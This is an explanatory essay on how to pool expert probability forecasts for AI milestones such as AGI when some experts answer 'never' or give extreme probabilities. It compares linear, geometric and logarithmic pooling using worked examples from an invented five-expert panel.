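# Pooling expert forecasts when some experts answer "never" or give extreme probabilities

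## What does a forecast look like when it includes "never"?

Pooling expert forecasts means combining the probabilities that several people give for the same event into a single forecast. Anyone who plans from expert opinion has to do this somehow, even if only by picking the middle answer. It is hardest when the event might come soon, late or never, as with human-level AI, because the experts then disagree about whether it will happen as well as when.

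In late 2026, informed forecasts of that date differed by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an expert panel surveyed in spring gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100 at all.

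The milestones differ. Lifland and colleagues mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The panel had to imagine a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such differences in definition can change a forecast date considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But it also finds that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so clearer definitions would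 leave much of the disagreement in place.

### Curves, tails and log odds

A date forecast gives an expert's probability that the event will have happened by each year. Plotted, these probabilities form a curve that never falls over time, called a cumulative distribution function. The median is the year the curve reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the years it reaches 10% and 90%. All such points are called quantiles.

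Real date forecasts tend to be wide and lopsided. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, held at the time for when AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. The median was 2030, and 10% of the probability lay more than 25 years away. Ord's own forecast, for AI that transforms the world, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord objects to quoting only the median because, he says, almost everyone hears "four years" as "between three and five".

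The long stretch on the right of such a forecast matters a good deal for pooling. Take two invented forecasts, both with a median ten years from now. In the first, the probability that the event is still to come halves every ten years, so 10% remains after 33 years and 1% after 66. In the second, the probability that it is still to come after t years is 10 / (10 + t), so 10% remains after 90 years and 1% after 990. The second forecast has a heavy tail, meaning that its probability falls off so slowly that very late dates still have a meaningful share. Ord's forecast, with a tenth of its probability more than a century out, is closer to the second.

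Some pooling rules use log odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p divided by 1 − p, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4, or four to one. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, 99% has 4.60 and 1% has −4.60. The same change in probability changes the log odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log odds, while going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70. The log odds of 0% are minus infinity and those of 100% are plus infinity, so the step from 0% to 1% is infinite.

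### The infinite average date

The never-probability is the probability an expert gives that the event will never happen. An expert whose never-probability is 10% draws a curve that climbs towards 90% and levels off there. Textbooks call such a curve "improper" because an ordinary distribution has to reach 100%. The simple repair is to allow infinity as a possible date and put the missing 10% there, as Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026) set out in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*.

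That repair has a price. With one of the possible dates at infinity, the average date is infinite too, however small the probability attached to it. The arithmetic is short. Let T be the number of whole years until the event. Its expected value is the sum

P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …

in which each term is the probability that the event is still to come after that many years. If the never-probability is q, no term is ever smaller than q, so the first N terms add up to at least q × N, and this grows without limit as N does. For an expert who is 98% sure that the event will happen, q is 2%. A thousand years of terms then contribute at least 20 years to the average, and a million years contribute at least 20,000. Nothing the expert believes about the next few decades can offset this.

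Koby Lewis applies this to everyday talk in *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* (2026). Someone who claims a "two-year timeline" but admits any chance that AGI never comes cannot mean the average of all the possibilities, which is infinite, or undefined if infinity doesn't count as a date. Lewis suggests that the speaker might mean the average over only the cases in which AGI arrives. That average is usually finite, but a heavy tail can make it infinite, as in the second invented forecast above, where the event is certain to happen eventually. The speaker might also mean the median, which Lewis guesses is what most people intend.

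The median remains usable because it depends only on where the curve crosses 50%, not on whether the probability beyond that point falls in 2150 or at infinity. An expert's median is therefore finite as long as they think the event is more than 50% likely ever to happen. The same holds for other quantiles. For example, the 90th percentile is a real year only if the expert is more than 90% sure that the event will happen, and below 90% it should be recorded as "never".

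### Whether and when

A forecast with a never-probability contains two separate opinions, and it is often clearer to write them apart:

P(by year t) = P(ever) × P(by t, given ever)

The first factor is a single number. The second is an ordinary date forecast that does reach 100%. Together they make a two-part forecast.

Medical statisticians have used the same split since the 1940s for groups of patients in which some will never relapse. They call the result a cure model. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write it as F(t) = p × F₀(t), where p is the share of patients who are not cured and F₀ is the distribution of relapse times among them. The algebra is the same for a forecast, but p in a cure model is a proportion of a population, whereas P(ever) is one person's degree of belief about one event.

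The expert panel's AGI answers have this form. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance of it by 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not is about 2057, and the headline year of 2050 answers the narrower question of when AGI comes if it comes this century. (The product is only a rough guide to the panel, because multiplying two medians does not in general give the median of the experts' own products.)

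The panel's first question covered the period up to 2100 rather than all future time. Statisticians also use fixed horizons. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (2026), for example, defines a cured patient as one who has no event before a fixed horizon H. A fixed horizon makes the question easier to answer and, in principle, possible to score, but it groups people who expect the event in 2130 with people who think it impossible. The panel's question was whether more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the remaining 20% also includes the possibility that AGI arrives but they don't agree that it has.

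If a survey stops at 2100, no later calculation can separate "never" from "after 2100". Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe the same problem in medical trials. If a trial ends before every patient who is going to relapse has done so, cured patients look the same in the data as those who will relapse later, and the cured share has no unique estimate.

### What an expert may mean by "never"

On a survey form "never" is one word, or a 0% beside every date. At least five different opinions can lie behind it.

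An expert may think the event is impossible in principle. This depends largely on how the expert defines the milestone. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. An expert who requires consciousness, and thinks no machine can have it, will put the probability of "never" at 100%, and no engineering result will lower it.

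Perhaps more often, "never" means "not within any period I care about". The same meaning applies in cure models when the event is death. Nobody is immune to death, so Mudunkotuwa and colleagues advise reading the cured share as the patients whose risk becomes negligible after long enough follow-up. Similarly, an expert who expects human-level AI in three thousand years, if civilisation lasts, may well tick "never". Ticking "never" instead of giving that date makes no difference to the median or to any plan that ends this century, but it makes the average date infinite rather than large.

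People may also prevent the event. Lewis mentions an indefinite ban on AGI development, as well as an earlier catastrophe unrelated to AGI, which need not be deliberate. The probability of a ban is a forecast about politics, and not all experts include it. Lifland and colleagues give their 2027 date on the condition that no substantial deliberate slowdown takes place, and they call for one in the same post. Suppose two experts both think the event is 90% likely by 2060 if nobody stops it, and both see a 20% chance of a lasting ban before it can happen. If one assumes no ban and the other accounts for the possibility, the first will answer 90% and the second 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. A pooling rule would treat them as 18 points apart even though they agree on both probabilities.

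An expert who answers 0% may mean a small probability that the form could not record. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post, describes a 2023 survey in which the wording changed the answers. Respondents who gave their estimate of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed some rare events for comparison, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. On the log-odds scale these answers are −2.9 and −16.5. A form that accepts only whole percentages would record the second as 0%, with log odds of minus infinity. It is hard to say which figure is nearer to what people believe, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind, and the same may be true of experts who answer 0%.

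Finally, the expert may be rejecting the question. By September 2026 OpenAI was saying that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model. Musser found Agüera y Arcas arguing that AGI came with the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, arguing that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models do. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Someone who takes Goertzel's view far enough may decide that no date could be right, and leave the form blank or write "never". Ord, in the Forethought essay, defends the question by comparing it to asking when hikers will enter a cloud. They cannot name the minute at which they enter it, but the idea of being inside it is clear enough for them to rope themselves together beforehand. If the sceptic still rejects the question, the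 "never" on the form is not a probability, and averaging it with the others as 0% attributes to the sceptic a forecast they did not make.

A zero that stands for a tiny probability can reasonably be replaced with a tiny positive number, but answers that reject the question should be counted separately. Published datasets seldom record why an expert gave an answer, so whoever pools the answers usually has only the number.

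### Five invented experts

The worked calculations in the following sections all use the same example panel of five experts. Each expert gives the probability that the same AI milestone will be reached by each of four dates, and the probability that it will ever be reached. The last two columns are calculated from the others, using linear interpolation when the median falls between two dates.

| Expert | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever | Never-probability | Median |
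|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 1% | 2030 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 98% | 2% | 2040 |
| C | 5% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 10% | about 2053 |
| D | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 30% | 2100 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | never |

The average date is infinite for all five experts, including A, who thinks the milestone is as likely as not to be reached by 2030. The median date is finite for four of them.

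D's forecast shows what the two-part form adds. D gives the milestone a 70% chance of ever being reached and, if it is reached, a median date of about 2080. D's overall median is 2100, two decades later, because D also gives a 30% chance that the milestone is never reached. The overall median alone could be misread as a belief in very slow progress.

E's forecast cannot be split in this way. E's P(ever) is zero, so the probability of any date "given ever" would be zero divided by zero, which leaves no timing forecast to average. E's log odds are minus infinity for every date. The panel does not include E's reason for answering "never", as is the case with most real data.

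Suppose a ministry has to decide how much to spend on preparing for this milestone, and wants one probability that it arrives by 2040. The experts give 80%, 50%, 30%, 5% and 0%. What single probability or curve should represent all five forecasts, and how much weight should A's 80% and E's "never" get?

Expert forecasts can be pooled in several ways. The linear pool takes the plain or weighted average of the experts' probabilities for each date. The geometric pool averages their log odds and converts the result back into a probability. The logarithmic pool applies the same idea to a whole distribution. For each outcome, it raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Quantile averaging averages the dates at which the experts reach a given probability, such as 50%. The median pool takes the middle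 expert's probability for each date. Trimming drops the highest and lowest answers for each date before averaging, while winsorizing replaces any answer beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Extremizing multiplies the log odds of an already pooled forecast by a factor above 1, which moves the probability towards 0 or 1.

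## What happens to "never" and to extreme tails when probabilities are averaged?

The simplest answer to the ministry is 33%, the plain average of the five experts' probabilities for 2040. Repeating the calculation for every date produces a whole curve. If F₁(t) is the first expert's probability that the milestone arrives by date t, and w₁ is that expert's weight, the linear pool of n experts is

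F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so equal weights are each 1/n. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the rule back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone, who considered a group that shares the same goals but disagrees about the probabilities. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, cite a 2019 review that found most applications still focus on this rule.

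Equal weights give these results for the example panel, with and without E:

| Pool | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 15.2% | 33.0% | 51.0% | 64.8% | 71.4% | about 2059 |
| A to D only | 19.0% | 41.3% | 63.8% | 81.0% | 89.3% | about 2048 |

"Never" needs no special treatment because E's forecast counts as 0% in every column. The pooled probability of "never" is 28.6%, the average of the experts' own probabilities, and E's answer accounts for 20 of those percentage points. As long as E answers "never", the pooled probability cannot exceed 80% for any date, however sure the other four experts become.

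E also moves the median by 11 years. If D switched to "never" as well, the median would be about 2075. If C then switched too, the pooled chance of the milestone ever arriving would be only 39%, so there would be no median date.

But E has no effect on the timing if the milestone does arrive. Dividing each pooled probability by the pooled chance of "ever" gives a conditional median of about 2043 in both rows. E gives no probability to any date and so adds nothing to this part of the forecast. For the same reason, D, who gives the milestone a 70% chance, counts for less in the timing than A, who gives it 99%. The order of the steps therefore matters with two-part forecasts. Pooling the full curves and then splitting the result gives a 46% chance of arrival by 2040, given that the milestone ever arrives, while splitting the four forecasts first and averaging their conditional dates equally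 gives 43%.

### When the average is exactly right

Suppose that exactly one of the five forecasts is right and that the ministry, not knowing which, gives each a 20% chance. The probability of arrival by 2040 is then 20% of A's figure, plus 20% of B's, and so on, which is the linear pool. On this reading, 33% is the ordinary probability of an event that depends on an unknown fact, namely who is right, rather than a compromise between the experts. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a guide to combining epidemic projections, similarly describes the rule as treating the forecasts as alternative possible futures, so the disagreement between them stays in the result as part of the uncertainty.

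The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* lists the conditions: one expert gives calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the other experts' answers add nothing useful, and whoever pools the forecasts has no idea which expert is the good one, even after seeing the answers.

That last condition is easy to break. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who all watch the same evidence unfold but stop at different times, which nobody else knows. Those who watch for longer tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a more extreme answer is some evidence that the expert knows more. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. But the simulated experts are calibrated by construction and give extreme probabilities only because of what they have learned, whereas a real expert who writes 0% on a survey may do so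 for other reasons.

The second condition fails when the experts hold different pieces of evidence. In the essay's example, two experts both start at 50%, each collects independent evidence, and each ends at 25%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds against the event by three, so together they make the odds nine to one against, and the right answer is 10%. Had both experts started at 10% and moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The linear pool gives 25% in both cases. It is hard to say how much this matters for AI, but Sarma and colleagues found wide disagreement even among people with the same data, so separate evidence is probably not the main source of disagreement.

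A less demanding justification for the linear pool comes from *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985), in which a decision maker treats the experts' probabilities as data and updates on them by Bayes' theorem. If the decision maker can say in advance only what the experts' answers will be on average, and wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition, the result is a linear pool that also includes the decision maker's own prior probability, with its own weight. The ministry's prior would therefore enter the pool as a sixth forecast, alongside those of the five experts.

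Either way, somebody has to choose the weights. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, asked eight experts about flows of steel through the US economy and weighted each expert by how well they answered test questions with known answers. If such a test cut E's weight to 5% and left the other four equal, the pool would give 39% by 2040, and the never-probability would fall from 28.6% to about 15%. But it isn't obvious which test questions would show who is good at forecasting human-level AI.

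### How far one answer can move the result

In an equally weighted pool of n experts, one expert can change the average probability by at most 1/n, by switching from 0% to 100%. In the example panel, the limit is 20 percentage points, so if E switched from "never" to certainty that the milestone will arrive by 2040, the pool would rise only from 33% to 53%. Averaging log odds has no such limit. *Average probabilities, not log odds* cites the limit as an advantage of averaging probabilities, because no single unreliable source can move a large average very far.

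The drawback is that the pool hardly distinguishes a small probability from a minute one. Suppose E instead answers 0.1% for 2040, or one chance in a thousand. The pool becomes 33.02%. If E answers 0.0001%, or one in a million, the pool becomes 33.00002%. Even if E had good grounds for the second answer rather than the first, the average would barely reflect them.

The essay argues that this is not necessarily a loss, because an extreme probability need not rest on strong evidence. In its example, two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 flips of a coin. One knows nothing special and gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Although 10% is less extreme, an expert would give it only if they had, or thought they had, remarkable information about the coin. This is a fair point about some extreme probabilities,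 but it doesn't settle whether E's rests on strong evidence.

The limit of 1/n also applies only to percentage points. In proportional terms, one expert can change the pool enormously when the others all give tiny probabilities. Another commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, a million times what nine of the ten believe, and anyone who trusted it would buy tickets. A reply gives an example with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance that a person will, within a year, catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

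The same effect occurs, less strongly, at the panel's nearest date, 2030. The five probabilities for arrival by then add up to 76 points, 50 of them from A. Without A, the pooled probability would be 6.5% instead of 15.2%. A ministry worried about an early arrival is therefore relying mostly on A, although A has only a fifth of the weight.

### Who controls the far tail

At the other end of the curve, the probability that the milestone is still to come becomes small. The pool averages this probability too, so the experts who put it highest account for a growing share of the pooled figure. In 2030 the five experts put it at 50%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%, and E accounts for 24% of the pooled figure, not much more than an equal share. By 2100 their figures are 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and E accounts for 57% of the pooled figure and A for less than 1%. E accounts for 70% of the pooled probability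 that the milestone never arrives.

If E were dropped, D would determine the tail instead. One expert with a heavy-tailed forecast can also dominate the tail when nobody says "never". Suppose 99 experts hold the first invented forecast from the previous section, in which the remaining probability halves every ten years, and one expert holds the second, which has a heavy tail. That one expert accounts for 48% of the pool's remaining probability after 100 years and 99.8% after 200 years. The pool's average date is infinite because that expert's average date is infinite.

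A pool can have heavier tails than its members even when none of the experts gives a heavy-tailed forecast. Wang and colleagues note that a linear pool of ordinary bell curves can have fat tails and several peaks.

Dong and colleagues regard this as caution. A linear pool never rules out a value that any of the experts finds plausible. That seems right for a planner who wants to know what could happen, but it makes the late part of a pooled curve a poor guide to what the group thinks. In the example panel, the 35% chance that it has not happened by 2100 comes mainly from E and D.

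### Too much spread

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which they give 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that if experts are well calibrated, combining their distributions by a linear rule, such as averaging, can only make calibration worse. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, generalised this result and a 2010 result of their own about yes-or-no events. They also showed that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is too spread out.

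Their proof uses the probability that each expert had given to an event happening by the date it actually happened. Over many questions, a calibrated expert's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The pool's probability for each question is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Unless the experts' probabilities always move together, the pool's probabilities have a variance below 1/12 and bunch towards the middle. The actual dates then fall in the middle of the pooled distribution too often and in its tails too rarely. The argument uses only the order of the dates, so "never" can be treated as the last date.

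For a single probability, too much spread means an answer too close to 50%. If the two experts with independent evidence both start at 50% and both arrive at 75%, the event happens 90% of the time, but the pooled probability is 75%.

For a number such as a count of cases, the excess shows up in the variance. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement always adds to it. Howerton and colleagues pool two bell curves, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The average variance is 62.5 and the disagreement adds 100, so the pool has a standard deviation of about 12.7, larger than that of either forecast. It also has two peaks. In a calibrated forecast, the variance should on average match the squared error. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement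 and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasts, where the pool's variance averages about 4.2 and its squared error only 2.8.

All this assumes calibrated experts, but experts are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. The extra spread from averaging then helps. Hora found that an equally weighted average of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, most of the improvement came with the first five or six experts. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps to explain why the linear pool has done so well in practice. But averaging reduces overconfidence only if the experts disagree. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, a pool of overconfident experts with similar views stays overconfident, while a more diverse group tends towards underconfidence.

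Forecasters with a long record can measure which of the two errors they have and correct it. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, predict the date of the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and nearby areas from two sets of simulated weather. Some simulations end before a freeze occurs, and those in the shorter set run for only 46 days. They count these cases as "later than the last day simulated", not as "never". They test the linear pool and also formulas with extra parameters that can narrow or widen the result, which they estimate from past forecasts and freezes. Wu and Griffin keep adjusting the correction as new exchange rates and inflation figures come in.

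An AI milestone arrives at most once, so there is no series of past outcomes from which to estimate such a correction. The example panel disagrees enough to make its pool underconfident if the experts are calibrated. But A gives 99% by 2100 and E gives 0%, so at least one of them will be badly wrong, which points towards overconfidence. Whether 51% by 2060 is too cautious depends on which effect is larger, and we can't determine that from the five forecasts.

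### What happens as the years pass

Suppose the milestone has not been reached by 2060. A had given this outcome a probability of 5%, B 20%, C 40%, D 80% and E 100%. If one of the five forecasts is right, the ministry has learned something about which one. By Bayes' theorem, each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that expert gave to the outcome. The old weights were all 20% and the five probabilities add up to 245%, so E's weight rises to 100/245, or 41%, and A's falls to 5/245, or 2%.

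If the milestone has not arrived by 2060, the pooled probability that it ever will falls from 71.4% to 41.6%. The original pool had 20.4 percentage points after 2060 and 28.6 on "never". Only those 49 points are still possible, and 20.4 is 41.6% of 49.

Now suppose that the ministry goes back to the same experts in 2060, asks for their updated forecasts and averages them afresh. A had put 4 points on the years after 2060 and 1 on "never", so A now says 80%. By the same calculation B says 90%, C 75% and D 62.5%, while E still says 0%. The average is 61.5%. The experts, their original opinions and the evidence are identical, yet the two procedures are 20 points apart. The gap depends on when the ministry checks:

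| No milestone by | A's updated weight | E's updated weight | "Ever", updating the pool | "Ever", averaging afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 12% | 24% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| 2040 | 6% | 30% | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| 2060 | 2% | 41% | 41.6% | 61.5% |
| 2100 | 1% | 57% | 18.8% | 30.0% |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if this gap is always zero, meaning that pooling the forecasts and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating each forecast and then pooling. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit the term to Madansky, who used it in 1964. Evidence counts as shared only if everyone agrees on how probable it would be under each possible answer. The passing of 2060 qualifies because all five experts agree that it rules out every earlier date and does not distinguish among the later ones. The linear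 pool with fixed weights is therefore not externally Bayesian, while the geometric pool is.

How serious this is depends on why the ministry averaged the forecasts. If it believed that one of the experts was right, the mistake lies in the new average, which still gives A as much weight as E even though A's forecast has done so badly by 2060. Updating the weights on the evidence removes the inconsistency. A rule that passes the test with fixed weights does so by not using the experts' successes and failures to judge them, which is an odd thing to want if the ministry thinks one of them is right. If the ministry chose equal weights for some other reason, such as fairness between schools of thought, it has no obvious grounds for changing them later and has to accept the inconsistency. In their philosophical survey *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) conclude that no single rule suits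 every occasion.

The updated weights also have weaknesses. Wu and Griffin point out that weighting forecasts by their probability of being right is optimal only if one of them is right. If none is, the weight goes to whichever has been least wrong. E would also get the same weight if the event had not happened by 2060 and "never" had meant only "not this century". The 41% weight would then be justified, but the 41.6% probability that the event ever happens would be too low, because the calculation treats "never" as literal.

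Official surveys usually recruit a new panel each time and weight every expert equally. A ministry that runs such a survey every decade therefore doesn't give sceptics more weight than optimists after years in which the event did not happen. To adjust the weights, it would have to keep the old forecasts and record who made each one.

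## Why can a single near-zero answer control a geometric pool?

An average of probabilities hardly changes whether E says one in a thousand or one in a million. A ministry that thinks this difference should count for more can average log odds instead. E's answer then has a large effect on the pooled forecast, and an answer of exactly 0% makes that forecast 0% whatever A, B, C and D say.

For a yes-or-no question, the geometric pool of n experts is the probability p that satisfies

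ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

where p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is that expert's weight, and the weights sum to 1. With equal weights, this amounts to multiplying the experts' odds together and taking the nth root. For arrival by 2040, A to D have odds of 4, 1, 3/7 and 1/19. The product is 0.090, its fourth root is 0.548, and odds of 0.548 mean a probability of 35.4%. The linear pool of the same four experts is 41.3%.

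The logarithmic pool does the same for a question with several possible outcomes. The pooled probability of outcome j is

p(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ

where c is whatever number makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1. With only two outcomes, this is the geometric pool again. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a weather forecast. One expert gives 60% to sun, 36% to cloud and 4% to rain, which as odds is 15:9:1. Another gives 75%, 5% and 20%, or 15:1:4. Multiplying the matching numbers and taking square roots gives 15:3:2, so the pool is 75% sun, 15% cloud and 10% rain.

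### The case for multiplying

Suppose an outsider with no special knowledge gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider gives it one in 1,000. The geometric pool is 1.04%. If the insider says one in 10,000 instead, the geometric pool falls to 0.33%. The linear pool is about 5% in both cases, so it loses almost all of the insider's information.

Log odds are a natural scale for this because they measure evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a person's log odds after seeing evidence equal their prior log odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. If all the experts started from the same prior, averaging their log odds gives the prior log odds plus the average strength of their evidence. Neyman illustrates the advantage with a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the others 49.98% each. Another expert does the same with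 the second bed. Anyone who hears both reports should be nearly sure that the monster is under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it 49.98%.

The logarithmic pool is also externally Bayesian. Suppose again that the milestone has not arrived by 2060. With the linear pool, updating the old pool and averaging the experts' updated forecasts gave answers 20 points apart. If the ministry instead pools the full distributions of A to D logarithmically, both routes give a 73.6% chance that the milestone ever arrives. Each expert updates by dividing all their remaining probabilities by a single number, 0.05 for A and 0.8 for D, and these numbers cancel when the pool is rescaled. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that under certain regularity conditions no other formula has this property. According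 to the survey *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), other externally Bayesian rules exist, but they have no simple structure.

The same cancellation helps with two-part forecasts. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that the relative chances of the remaining outcomes are the same whether the others are ruled out before or after logarithmic pooling. For A to D, the chance of arrival by 2040, given that the milestone ever arrives, is 42% whether the ministry splits the forecasts before or after pooling. The linear pool gave 43% one way and 46% the other.

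Another argument starts from the rules used to score forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that each proper rule that meets a mild technical condition has a matching way to pool. The logarithmic rule matches the logarithmic pool, and the quadratic (Brier) rule, which is based on squared error, matches the linear pool.

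In their theorem, a forecaster is paid according to their forecast's score and pays each expert that expert's score multiplied by the expert's weight. The matching pool gives the forecaster the largest guaranteed profit, and the profit is the same whatever happens. For example, suppose two equally weighted experts give 0.1% and 50%, and scoring is logarithmic. The logarithmic pool is 3.07% and earns a profit of 0.32 whether or not the event occurs. The linear pool is 25.05% and earns 2.42 if the event occurs but only 0.06 if it doesn't.

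Choosing between the scoring rules is partly a value judgement. Neyman and Roughgarden say that someone who uses the logarithmic rule treats 1% and 0.1% as quite different, while someone who uses the quadratic rule treats them as very similar. The guarantee only compares the pool's score with the experts' average score. If an expert gives 0% to something that then happens, that expert's logarithmic score is minus infinity and so is the average, which means any pool meets the guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore leave out forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% when they apply the logarithmic rule.

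### One zero against four experts

E gives a probability of 0% at every date, which is minus infinity in log odds. Adding finite numbers to minus infinity still gives minus infinity, so the geometric pool of all five experts is 0% for 2030, 2040, 2060, 2100 and "ever". It would still be 0% if 99 experts agreed with A and only E dissented.

Giving E less weight doesn't help, because minus infinity multiplied by any positive weight is still minus infinity. Only a weight of exactly zero removes the veto. Some methods for choosing weights do assign zeros. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) tested one that makes the pooled distribution as uncertain as possible. In an example with four experts, it gave one expert all the weight and the other three none.

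The usual repair is a floor, a small positive number that replaces any zero. This is a form of winsorizing, which analysts of AI surveys have also used. The ministry then has to pick the number:

| E's 0% replaced by | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 43.8% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.0% | 13.4% | 32.9% | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.01% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 23.6% | 48.6% | 61.4% |
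| One in a million | 1.0% | 3.8% | 11.0% | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| E left out | 9.7% | 35.4% | 69.8% | 90.3% | 94.7% |

The pooled median is about 2069 with a floor of 1% and about 2085 with a floor of 0.1%. With a floor of 0.01% it falls after 2100, and with a floor of one in a million there is no median date. All four floors are reasonable readings of a "0%" on a survey form. None is based on anything E said, but the choice among them changes the pooled probability for 2060 by 33 percentage points.

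If one expert in a panel of five answers 0%, every tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the pooled odds by 0.63, the fifth root of one tenth. If only one expert in a panel of 100 answers 0%, the multiplier is 0.98, so the choice of floor matters little. If a fifth of the 100 answer 0%, the multiplier is 0.63 again.

A forecast of 100% also acts as a veto. If E dropped out and A raised their figure for 2060 from 95% to 100%, the pool would be 100%, even though D gives only 20%.

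### When the forecasts do not overlap

If A gives 100% for 2060 and E gives 0%, the ministry has to add plus infinity to minus infinity, so the pool is undefined. The logarithmic pool is also undefined if every outcome gets a zero from at least one expert, because all the products are then zero and can't be rescaled to sum to 1. In *Geometric Pooling*, a paper about how two people should combine their opinions, Pettigrew and Weisberg therefore define the pool only if at least one outcome gets a positive probability from both people.

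With more than two experts, it isn't enough for every pair to overlap. Suppose three experts each rule out a different one of three periods and split their probability between the other two. Any two of them agree that one of the periods is possible, but no period is possible according to all three.

A small overlap between forecasts can cause almost as much trouble as no overlap. Suppose one expert spreads their probability evenly over 2030 to 2050 and another spreads theirs evenly over 2045 to 2070. The first gives the years 2045 to 2050 a 25% chance, and the second gives them 20%. The logarithmic pool gives those five years a 100% chance.

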